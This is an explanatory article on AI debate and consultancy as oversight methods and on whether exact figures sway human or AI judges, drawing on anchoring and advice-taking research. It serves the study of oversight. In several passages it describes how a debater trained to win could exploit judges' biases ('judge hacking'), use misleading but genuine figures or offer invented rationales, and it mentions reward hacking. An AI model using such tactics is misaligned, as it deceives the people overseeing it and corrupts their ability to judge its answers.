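# Numerical specificity and persuasion in AI debate and oversight

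## What are AI debate, advisor-style oversight and numerical specificity?

AI debate is a way to supervise AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer to accept. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and usually knows less about the question than either debater. In consultancy, the advisor-style alternative, the judge hears a single AI system argue for one answer, which may be wrong. Both methods use the judge's decision to guide training or action, so anything that sways judges for reasons other than truth is a weakness in them. Numerical specificity, the use of an exact figure ("37.4%") where a round number, a range or a word would have been enough, may be one such weakness. An exact figure suggests that someone measured something, but a language model can write one without any measurement.

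### Why judges need help

Developers train AI assistants partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This assumes that people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tasks where that assumption fails because there are no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a large set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. The paper also argues that if training rewards whatever reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

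The difficulty appears even in mathematics, where checking is unusually good. Mathematicians can use proof checkers, which don't exist for most questions about medicine or policy. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of preprints covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days later, 42% had a complete machine-checkable proof, and there had been 3 withdrawals and 14 repairs (repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics). Even after a machine has checked a proof, a person must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the question. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much was left for people to check in ten results that OpenAI had published in August. The checked proofs ran to 20.6 megabytes and the statements needing a human reader to only 55.6 kilobytes,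 but those statements contained 218 custom definitions that only an expert can audit.

People can also misjudge how well they have checked something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident.

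### How a debate runs

The idea of using a second AI system to expose the first one's errors comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI. Their basic game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
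5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Suppose the question is whether a treatment cut hospital readmissions by more than 30%. Debater A says yes, the fall was 37.4%. Debater B says no, it was between 20% and 30%. The true figure is 26%, so B is right, but the judge must decide from the exchange alone. Developers use the verdicts on many such questions to train the debaters, which can be two copies of one model. After training, a developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

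In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates among people, most of them from New York University's debate team, about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge first wrote down a probability for each of two answers. The debaters then submitted opening statements simultaneously, after which the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge revised the probabilities every round, where the debaters could see them, and chose when to end the debate.

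Their scoring rules show what each party is playing for:

judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

debater's score = log₂(q)

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, and q is the judge's final probability for the answer the debater was defending. Zero is the best possible score. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the correct answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. The debater who defended that answer scores −0.32 and the opponent −2.32. The judge's rule rewards honest probabilities, because overstating certainty loses far more points when the judge is wrong than it gains when the judge is right. The debater's score depends only on what the judge ends up believing, whether or not it is true. The experimenters could score the judge only because they knew the correct answer, which nobody will know in the cases debate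 is meant for.

In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues also let both agents choose what to argue, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, which guarantees that the wrong answer has a defender. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also examined an intermediate version called "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it would choose and the other argues for the opposite answer.

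### How a consultancy runs

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to measure what the second debater adds. The judge sees the same question and the same two answers but hears from only one expert, the consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The consultant, the only participant who has read the story, tries to persuade the judge that the assigned answer is correct. The two take turns, and the judge can ask questions and, as in debate, decides when to stop. The consultant gets twice a debater's character limit, so that each round can hold as much argument as a round of debate.

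They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the model therefore learns to sound truthful. The coin toss makes the set-up harsher than ordinary use, since a decent model is wrong less than half the time. In "open consultancy", the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges there were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as the judge in a consultancy. A hospital manager who asks a chatbot about the readmissions treatment and is told "37.4%" is in that position, with no debater B to object.

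Judges have generally done better with debate than with consultancy, most recently in the human trial in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The gain over judges who get no help is less consistent.

### The premise that lies are harder to defend

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, and models the judge as a fast algorithm H. Working alone on a question q, the judge can settle only what H(q) can compute, the class of problems called P. If one agent may supply a piece of evidence x for checking, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. Adding an opponent who can reply with y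 extends this to questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", and each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" condition. With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe to be far larger than NP. The judge sees only one branch of the tree of possible arguments, which the two strong opponents choose through their arguments.

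Suppose the treatment behind the disputed statistic ran in 64 hospitals. To defend 37.4%, debater A must state how many readmissions there were before and after the treatment, first in total and then for each half of the hospitals. The halves must add up to the totals, so if a total is false, at least one half's count is also false, and B points to it. A then splits that half, and the process repeats. After six halvings, the dispute is about one hospital, whose records the judge can read. Irving and colleagues work through this procedure for counting prime numbers and note that the mean of a large data set needs the same kind of repeated narrowing. Debates in experiments tend to be shorter. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues used three rounds by default, which would narrow the dispute only to eight hospitals.

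The debate also has to narrow to evidence that neither debater can fake. The 2018 paper observes that there is no useful debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. Without the hospital records, the judge can't check either "37.4%" or "between 20% and 30%" and will have to choose between them on other grounds, one of which could be how exact each figure sounds.

Irving and colleagues described their premise as an empirical matter and listed reasons why human judges might fall short of it. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They may also lose track of a long exchange, and they find probabilistic arguments difficult. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a judge's random errors, which should average out over training, from systematic errors, which a model can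 learn to exploit because they always point the same way. Researchers call this exploitation judge hacking, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) encountered it when they trained debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A tendency to believe whichever debater gives the more precise number would be a systematic error.

Buhl and colleagues also discuss obfuscated arguments as a threat to the premise. Such an argument contains a flaw, but finding it would take more computation than either debater has. An honest debater could therefore lose to an opponent who cites a false figure, even if the judge has no biases.

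### Number, precision, confidence and quantity

"Debater A used numbers and debater B didn't" can describe several situations, and an experiment on one of them is weak evidence about the others. Each row below changes one feature of A's claim.

| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a number at all | "Readmissions fell sharply." | "Readmissions fell by about 40%." |
| Precision | "Readmissions fell by about 40%." | "Readmissions fell by 37.4%." |
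| Stated confidence | "Readmissions may have fallen by 37.4%." | "Readmissions certainly fell by 37.4%." |
| Many statistics | "Readmissions fell by 37.4%." | "Readmissions fell by 37.4%, across 64 hospitals and 11,820 patients, over 18 months." |

The true fall is 26%, so every figure A gives for it is wrong. Accuracy is how close a figure is to the truth, and it varies independently of all four features. "About 40%" is both less precise and less accurate than "37.4%", since it is off by 14 percentage points instead of 11.4. "26.3%" would be as precise as "37.4%" but off by only 0.3 points. B's range is imprecise, but it contains the true value and supports the correct answer to the question.

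Confidence is easy to confuse with precision, partly because speakers often state it as a number. In "I am 95% sure that readmissions fell by 37.4%", 95% is the speaker's confidence and 37.4% is the estimated fall. A speaker can also be highly confident in a rough estimate. B might say "I am 90% sure it was between 20% and 30%", and could honestly claim even more confidence by widening the range. Stated confidence deserves belief if the speaker is well calibrated, which means that about nine in ten of the claims they make with 90% confidence turn out true. A judge cannot assess calibration from a single claim, and a judge who meets a debater only once has no track record to consult.

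The extra statistics in the last row could be correct, and the treatment may well have run in 64 hospitals for 18 months. These details don't help establish whether the fall was 37.4% or 26%, but they may give the impression that someone looked closely.

Some versions of debate depend on numbers and would not work if numbers were removed altogether. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. In the newer protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one agent breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each.

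### Measuring whether a number sways the judge

When the judge gives an estimate, researchers can measure how far a piece of advice moved it. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first guesses that readmissions fell by 20%, then hears A's figure of 37.4% and settles on 26%. The weight of advice is (26 − 20) / (37.4 − 20) = 6 / 17.4, or 0.34, so the judge moved about a third of the way to A's figure. A value of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that the judge adopted it fully. The value is negative if the judge moves away from the advice and above 1 if the judge overshoots it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. It also requires the advice to be a single number, so a range like B's has to be converted to one, for example by taking its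 midpoint.

It measures influence, not accuracy. In this example, the judge moved a third of the way toward bad advice and, by luck, reached exactly the true value. A change in the judge's estimate also doesn't always change the verdict. Starting from 20%, the judge would have to give A's figure a weight above about 0.57 for the estimate to pass 30% and the answer to change from no to yes.

For verdicts, then, researchers need another test, and a good one gives the same cue to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with detective stories whose culprits they knew. For each story they generated a plain debate, then versions in which one side alone used a rhetorical device. Sometimes that side was accusing the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, and the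 other side's text stayed unchanged. Their main statistical model is

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX

where X is +1 if side A uses the device, −1 if side B does, and 0 if neither does. A positive β means that verdicts shift towards whoever uses the device. Judges are swayed regardless of accuracy if that shift appears both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. It takes a separate look at the two cases to establish this, because β averages over them and could come out positive on the strength of one alone.

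Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of judges in the readmissions debate correctly side with B when both debaters use round numbers. If only A gives an exact figure, B's share falls to 60%, and if only B does, it rises to 80%. Precision then gains either debater ten percentage points. Average accuracy across these two versions is still 70%, so the effect would not show up in a trial that reported only overall accuracy. If A's exact figure had left B's share at 70% while B's raised it to 80%, the judges would have been telling a sound figure from an unsound one, which debate is supposed to help them do. The comparison also has to keep the claim fixed. Replacing "about 37%" with "37.4%" changes only the precision, whereas replacing "more than 30%" with "37.4%" also changes what A is asserting.

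A judge can have good reason to trust exact figures. Outside the laboratory, people who quote a decimal have often measured something, so their precision may be a fair sign of knowledge. Precision stops being informative when an experimenter can add it to either side's argument at will. The same would happen in training if both debaters learned that precision helps them win.

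## Why do precise numbers carry more weight than round ones, and how reliable is the effect?

People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have just considered, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025), 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. For each river, they were given a hint that was about double or half the true length, and they knew whether the truth lay above or below it. Their estimates still averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, for rivers of the same average length.

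The precision effect is a narrower claim, that an exact anchor keeps estimates closer to it than a round anchor of nearly the same size does. It dates from *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008), in which Janiszewski and Uy reported five studies. In one kind of task, people saw a product's selling price and guessed what the retailer had paid for it. Their guesses stayed closer to the selling price when it was precise. The first study was small, with 43 students, according to Replication Index's review of the paper, *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018).

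If the effect carries over to debate, a judge's estimate of the fall in readmissions would stay closer to debater A's figure if A said "37.4%" than if A said "about 40%". Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs, and their explanations lead to different expectations about an AI speaker.

### Smaller steps on a finer scale

In Janiszewski and Uy's own explanation, scale granularity, people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. A round anchor brings to mind a coarse scale with large steps, and a precise anchor a fine scale with small ones. Suppose a judge is deciding whether a fall was more than 30%, finds A's figure too high, and takes three steps down. A judge who starts from "about 40%" and moves in steps of five points reaches 25% and decides against A. A judge who starts from "37.4%" and moves in steps of one point reaches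 34.4% and sides with A.

This account does not depend on who supplied the number, so an exact figure from a spreadsheet should be as persuasive as one from an eloquent opponent.

The idea that people adjust in steps has mixed support. Röseler and colleagues describe an experiment by Frech and others in which people in a price negotiation recorded every adjustment they made, and moved away from the anchor in one direction by smaller and smaller amounts. But if anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should leave them nearer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people, preregistering their hypotheses and analyses, and did not find the effect. In the river study, a time limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124 without significantly increasing the hints' influence. However, the hurried group reported feeling hardly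 any more time pressure than the others, which weakens the test. The researchers recommend discarding the current version of the model, though they still expect some kind of adjustment model to succeed.

### What exactness implies about the speaker

In conversation, people expect each other to give as much detail as the purpose requires and no more, and to say only what they have grounds for (Grice, 1975). Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, use these expectations to explain the precision effect: listeners assume that a speaker is only as exact as the evidence allows, and that the exactness matters. In a pilot study, they gave 45 people two reports of a marathon winner's time, one to the minute and one to the hundredth of a second, and 82% thought the more exact report was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind.

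On this view, precision should lose its influence when nobody chose it or when it has no bearing on the question. Zhang and Schwarz tested the first condition by asking 112 people online to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. Half read that this was the price at a major retailer. The others picked three online retailers, waited while a computer program appeared to fetch the prices, and were then told that the figure was the average for those shops. When the price came from the retailer, people estimated the cost at $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When it came from the program, they estimated the cost at $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

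Their other two studies used basketball statistics. Participants learned that LeBron James, then fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. They then estimated the accuracy of the player ranked eighth or 108th. For the eighth-ranked player, estimates averaged 41.0% after the round figure and 47.3% after the precise one. For the 108th, the averages were 32.0% and 27.9%, which did not differ significantly. Precision to a tenth of a point is useful for estimating the accuracy of a close rival but almost useless for a player a hundred places lower.

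The last study, with 70 students, tested whether James's figure affected estimates for the distant player at all. Students who saw no figure guessed 42%, against 34.0% after "50%" and 32.5% after "50.2%". Seeing a figure therefore lowered the estimates, whether or not it was precise. Ordinary anchoring would have pulled them toward 50%, but they moved away from it. Presumably students reasoned that if the fifth-best player made half his shots, the 108th must be much worse.

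Scale granularity does not easily explain these results, since $29.75 is equally fine-grained whoever reports it. The studies are also small. The comparison of retailer and program had about 28 people per group, which gives less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The finding that precision made no difference when a program supplied the price is therefore much less certain than it looks.

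Judges may respond to the precision of an AI's figures even though a machine produced them, because an AI debater differs from the program in the DVD experiment. That program appeared to average three prices from shops the participant had picked, and $29.75 was just the result of the arithmetic. An AI debater addresses a judge, selects what to mention, and could have written "about 40%" instead of "37.4%". On Zhang and Schwarz's account, the judge's reaction should depend on whether the judge thinks the debater chose to be exact in order to inform. A judge who treats the debater as a conversation partner should react as people did to the retailer, while one who thinks of it as a machine that emits text may react as they did to the program. The experiment does not show which attitude is more common among people who use conversational AI.

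Zhang and Schwarz also cite their earlier work, in which fine-grained expressions lost their advantage once the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent. Research on negotiation suggests that this is only weak protection in debate, where judges should be less swayed by precise numbers if they remember that debaters are self-interested by design.

### Seeming confident and well informed

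A third explanation is that precision improves the listener's opinion of the speaker. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found that people thought someone who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles", as InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reported. Participants also preferred the more precise speakers as advisors. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that these are impressions of confidence, which may not match the speaker's expertise.

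*Precise offers are potent anchors*, by Mason, Lee and colleagues, looked at impressions of knowledge in negotiations, where people have reason to distrust the other side. In one scenario, 247 people imagined selling a textbook and received an offer of $20, $19.85 or $20.15. Those offered $20 asked for $10.56 more on average, while those offered a precise amount asked for $7.79 more. Because one precise offer was below $20 and the other above it, the size of the offer doesn't explain the difference. A scenario about a restaurant supply contract, with 85 managers and business students, gave a similar result.

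Mason and colleagues then had 130 pairs of people negotiate the price of a car, and told some of the buyers to open with a precise figure. Sellers responded to round offers by asking for $4,235 more, and to precise offers by asking for $3,197 more. The final price was $2,963 above a round opening offer and $2,256 above a precise one, but precision did not clearly change what buyers paid. Buyers who made precise offers had also tended to open higher, at $10,679 on average against $10,055. They ended up paying $12,932 against $13,022, a difference of $90 that could easily be chance.

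*How and Why Precise Anchors Distinctly Affect Anchor Recipients and Senders* reports the same two tendencies in three further experiments. A precise first offer influences the person who receives it more than a round one does, but people who have to make a precise offer choose a less extreme one. A model trained to win debates might not moderate its figures in this way, in which case it could make them both exact and extreme.

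To find out why sellers conceded more, Mason and colleagues asked 238 people about a buyer who offered $2,000, $1,865 or $2,135 for their used car. Participants thought the buyer had put more thought and research into the car's value when the offer was precise. This impression statistically accounted for only part of the reduction in counteroffers.

### When precision makes experts suspicious

If precision works by making a speaker look competent, it should fail with listeners who know that competent speakers don't use such precise numbers. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) tested this in five experiments with 1,320 people, after excluding 65 who had guessed that the topic was anchoring.

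For the first experiment, they recruited 223 German estate agents, with 17 years of experience on average, and 230 people in unrelated jobs. Everyone read a detailed listing for a house. The asking price had between two and eight exact digits, from €980,000 at the round end, through €978,790 or €981,210 at five digits, to €978,781.63 or €981,218.37 at eight. Participants made a counteroffer and stated the most they would pay. With d as the number of exact digits and prices in thousands of euros, the best-fitting equations for that maximum were:

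amateurs: maximum price = 543.2 + 29.5d

experts: maximum price = 481.0 + 101.3d − 10.55d²

The amount amateurs were willing to pay rose steadily as the price became more precise, from about €602,000 at two digits to €779,000 at eight. For the experts, who were estate agents, it rose from €641,000 to a peak of about €724,000 near five digits, then fell to €616,000 at eight, so they were willing to pay less after the most precise price than after the round one. The second experiment used a diamond necklace priced at about €180,000, with 207 jewellers and goldsmiths as the experts, and produced the same two patterns.

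The third, fourth and fifth experiments compared only three levels of precision. In the third, the most exact price was €25,748,637 for a chemical plant. This price had no cents, so experts could not have been reacting just to the absurdity of including them. The fourth and fifth added a condition in which the speaker explained the source of the exact figure. The table gives the average maximum price each group would pay.

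| Group and item | Round | Moderately precise | Very precise | Very precise, with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents, chemical plant | €19.64m | €21.95m | €19.85m | not tested |
| Mechanics, used car | €21,875 | €23,285 | €23,586 | €24,222 |
| Car salespeople, used car | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Recruiters, starting salary | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

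The mechanics work with cars all day, but they negotiated about 5 sales a year against the salespeople's 134, and they responded to precise numbers as amateurs did. The salespeople's wariness evidently came from experience of how people make offers, not from knowledge of cars. This suggests that in an AI debate about hospital readmissions, a judge with medical knowledge could still be misled by false precision. The judge might benefit more from reading many such claims and learning how exact the honest ones tend to be.

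In the car experiment, the seller justified the price by saying it came from an expert's appraisal, corrected for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. In the salary experiment, the job candidate claimed to have worked out an average for the field and adjusted it for grades, qualifications and internships. With these rationales, ratings of the speaker's competence on a seven-point scale rose from 3.25 to 4.07 for the seller and from 2.87 to 3.82 for the candidate. The very precise figures then regained their influence, clearly among the salespeople (p = 0.007) and less certainly among the recruiters (p = 0.063).

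Both speakers named some inputs but didn't show the calculation, so listeners couldn't check from the materials how "a small scratch" led to €27,837.63. A language model can write that kind of explanation as easily as it can add decimal places to a number. Experts' suspicion of precise numbers given without a rationale may therefore offer little protection against a debater that has learned to mention a method. Loschelder and colleagues leave open whether an unconvincing rationale would also work.

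The evidence for the inverted U is weak in places. In each of the first two experiments, the difference in curvature between experts and amateurs narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.067 and p = 0.083). It became clear only when the researchers pooled all five experiments. In the pooled data, the correlation for a steady rise with precision was 0.21 among amateurs, and the correlation for an inverted U was 0.23 among experts. Both effects are modest, and each was about zero in the other group. A maximum price also has no correct value, so experts who resisted precision were less generous but no more accurate.

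Loschelder and colleagues expect the inverted U only where round numbers are the norm. They name share trading as a likely exception, because traders constantly see exact prices. Medicine and economics may well be exceptions too, because results there are routinely reported to one decimal place, and "37.4%" would not seem odd to a hospital statistician the way €981,218.37 did to an estate agent.

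In all five experiments, ratings of the speaker's competence accounted statistically for the effect of precision, and scale granularity did not. However, the researchers measured granularity indirectly, by counting the exact digits in people's counteroffers. *How attribution of competence and scale granularity explain the anchor precision effect* (2020) reports that, with a more direct measure, both mechanisms helped explain the effect in negotiation and estimation tasks. A judge could adjust in smaller steps and also think better of the speaker. The smaller steps don't require a speaker, so an AI debater whom nobody credits with competence might still benefit from them.

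Precise numbers don't always improve people's opinion of the speaker either. *Context, precision, and social perception* found in two experiments that the impression a precise number makes depends heavily on the setting. *Too precise to pursue*, by Lee, Loschelder and colleagues, found that precise opening prices can deter people from entering a negotiation at all. A debate judge can't opt out in this way, so debaters don't face that risk.

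### When it is rational to trust an exact figure

Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people made under uncertainty and found that the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information beyond people's stated confidence. Exact figures are rare in some settings, which makes them more noticeable. None of the 356 opening offers that Mason and colleagues collected from executives and business students was exact to the dollar, and fewer than 2% of 1,511 house listings had a price that exact.

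A short calculation shows when trust is justified. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker is informed. Informed speakers give an exact figure 80% of the time and uninformed speakers 20% of the time. Out of 100 speakers of each kind, 80 informed and 20 uninformed ones will give an exact figure, so the judge who hears one should now be 80% sure that the speaker is informed. A round figure should lower the judge's belief to 20%. In general:

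odds after an exact figure = odds before × (share of informed speakers who give exact figures ÷ share of uninformed speakers who do)

In the example, an exact figure multiplies even odds by 80/20 = 4, giving odds of four to one, or 80%. The result depends on this ratio, not on how often exact figures occur overall. If uninformed speakers notice that decimals are persuasive and start using them 50% of the time, an exact figure supports a belief of only 62%. Once they use them as often as informed speakers do, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50%. A judge who still followed the old rule would be 80% sure when only 50% was warranted.

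People are more likely to give a precise number when they know the figure than when they don't, because many are reluctant to invent a decimal and some fear that a colleague will ask where it came from. A model rewarded in training only for winning may have no such restraint.

Debate creates a second difficulty, because knowing that a speaker is informed may not help the judge decide who is right. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, both debaters had read the story, and one of them was defending the wrong answer. The judge needs to know how often exact figures come from the side that is right. A debater with full access to the hospital records can choose a figure that is exact, genuine and misleading, such as the fall at the hospital that did best.

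People may also be slow to change this habit when they have reason to. Thorsteinson reported in 2021 that precise offers influence counteroffers no less when people know that negotiators use precision as a tactic.

### How well does the effect hold up?

Loschelder and colleagues counted 49 published studies of anchor precision up to March 2016, and all 49 had found that more precise anchors have a stronger effect. This record is suspiciously consistent. Even if the effect were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, all 49 would succeed only about once in 56,000 tries. Probably some unsuccessful studies went unpublished, or researchers had enough freedom in their analyses to find what they were looking for.

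There have been few independent replications. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists only Chandler's attempt to repeat part of Janiszewski and Uy's work, and classes it as successful. Chandler again found that people adjusted less from precise anchors and that their motivation also affected how much they adjusted, but did not find an interaction that the original paper had reported. This is good evidence that the basic finding was not a fluke of one laboratory, but it covers only one task from one of the five original studies.

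There is far more evidence for anchoring in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, combines 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average of g = 0.825, where g is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. At this size, a randomly chosen person who saw a high anchor will give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who saw a low anchor about 72% of the time. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it. It shrank or vanished in some conditions, such as when the anchor was a random number or when people saw it without comparing it with anything.

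That average is weak evidence about precision because it measures the effect of seeing a high number instead of a low one, not the additional influence of an exact number over a round one. Anchoring could be as strong as the meta-analysis indicates even if precision added nothing.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested precision more directly. Despite its title, it is a new preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. The researchers varied several features of the anchoring task to see which ones changed the size of the effect. (The preprint of the meta-analysis describes a study with the same number of people, so the data are probably the same.) Precision had a small or null effect, as did financial incentives and a page break between the anchor and the estimate. Extreme anchors and mental distraction made anchoring stronger, while debiasing and anchors that were less informative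 about the answer made it weaker.

Studies of real purchases also give the precision effect little support. In *Anchoring in Payment*, Jung, Perfecto and Nelson report 16 field studies with 21,997 participants, most of them customers who could pay whatever they wanted. High and low anchors changed payments when they were far enough apart, but precision made no detectable difference. In one study, an online shop suggested either $14 or $28.88, and customers paid about the same. This is a crude test of precision, because the exact figure was also twice as large. The same researchers found large, reliable anchoring effects when people only imagined paying. That raises a more general worry, because Loschelder and colleagues' participants were also imagining, as were Mason and colleagues' in every study except the car negotiation, which was itself an exercise.

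The early and later studies disagree partly for statistical reasons. Measuring the difference between two anchoring effects as accurately as a single anchoring effect takes about four times as many people. Small studies of precision would have missed a modest effect most of the time, and those that found one would have tended to exaggerate it. If journals published mainly the positive results, the published effect would be much larger than the true one. Later studies have also failed to confirm other supposed influences on anchoring. Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 people in which anchoring was robust but its strength did not change with distraction, a warning, or enjoyment of hard thinking, which puts the metastudy's finding on distraction in dispute.

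The setting may also matter. In the metastudy, the experimenters supplied the anchors, and nobody was trying to convince participants that a figure was correct. If precision works mostly by making a speaker seem informed, it should have little effect there and more in a negotiation, where the number is somebody's claim. Anchoring itself varies in this way. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the final agreement. *Anchoring in economics*, which combines 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, found only a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments had suggested. The most direct evidence that the effect of precision depends on a speaker is Zhang and Schwarz's comparison of the retailer with the program, but it is weak evidence because each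 group had only 28 people.

Precision probably makes a number modestly more influential when a credible speaker states it, and has almost no effect otherwise. An AI debate resembles the first case more than the second, so the metastudy's null result doesn't show that debate judges are safe. The larger danger may come from how extreme an anchor is and how informative it seems, which the metastudy's exploratory analyses pointed to as the most influential features. If the same is true of debate judges, making A round "37.4%" to "about 40%" would do little to reduce the figure's influence and might increase it, since 40% is further from the true 26%.

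## Do people follow precise, confident advice even when it is wrong?

Experiments on advice are closer to consultancy than negotiation experiments are, because an advisor is supposed to be helping the listener, while a negotiator who names a price wants something from them. In the usual experiment, called the judge-advisor system, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. Participants are often paid according to their accuracy. Researchers report the result as a weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

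If participant and advisor are about equally good at the task, averaging their estimates (a weight of 0.5 on the advice) usually works best, because their errors partly cancel out. People tend to give the advice less weight than that. *Seeking advice* describes this underweighting as the most consistent finding in the field, and *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) reports it in both Germany and China.

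Averages can hide differences in how people use advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues combined over 100,000 responses from 49 studies and separated people who ignored the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. In the readmissions example, where changing the verdict took a weight above 0.57, nobody would change sides in the first case and 30% would in the second.

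People's habit of underweighting advice does not protect them when the advice is poor. In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, found that people moved towards advice even when it was useless, which they attribute to anchoring. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effect sizes from 17,296 people. The only unique predictor of greater weight on advice was information about the advisor that suggested the advice was good. A judge without such information can only go by the advice itself, including how exact it is and how sure the advisor sounds.

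### More precise advice

Schultze and Loschelder (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested two predictions from research on anchors in a preregistered experiment with 195 people. One was that people would follow advice more the more precise it was. The other was that advice-taking would rise with precision and then fall once the advice became too precise, a pattern experts had shown in negotiations. The results favoured the first prediction. Advice-taking rose with precision and did not fall at the highest levels, though some increases in precision made no difference.

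People who thought the advice was better also followed it more, and perceived quality statistically accounted for the effect of precision. Schultze and Loschelder take this as a sign that participants weren't just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They add that it doesn't establish that perceived quality caused people to follow the advice, because they varied precision but only measured perceived quality.

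The study's abstract describes no comparison of accurate with inaccurate advice. If the advice was about equally accurate at every level of precision, then precision was no sign of accuracy in this experiment, and giving precise advice more weight was unjustified, even if the habit serves people well elsewhere. Even then, the study would not show whether precision helps bad advice as much as good advice. It is evidence that precision makes advice more influential, but only indirect evidence that people follow precise advice when it is wrong.

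Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, found a similar effect for AI recommendations. In five studies, consumers rated recommendations more highly and were more willing to act on them when the information was in a precise format, and trust partly explained the difference. The size of the effect depended on the accuracy of the AI's information and the quality of the recommended product. This suggests that consumers don't respond to precision alone, though liking a recommendation is quite different from deciding correctly between two disputed claims.

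### Narrow ranges that miss the truth

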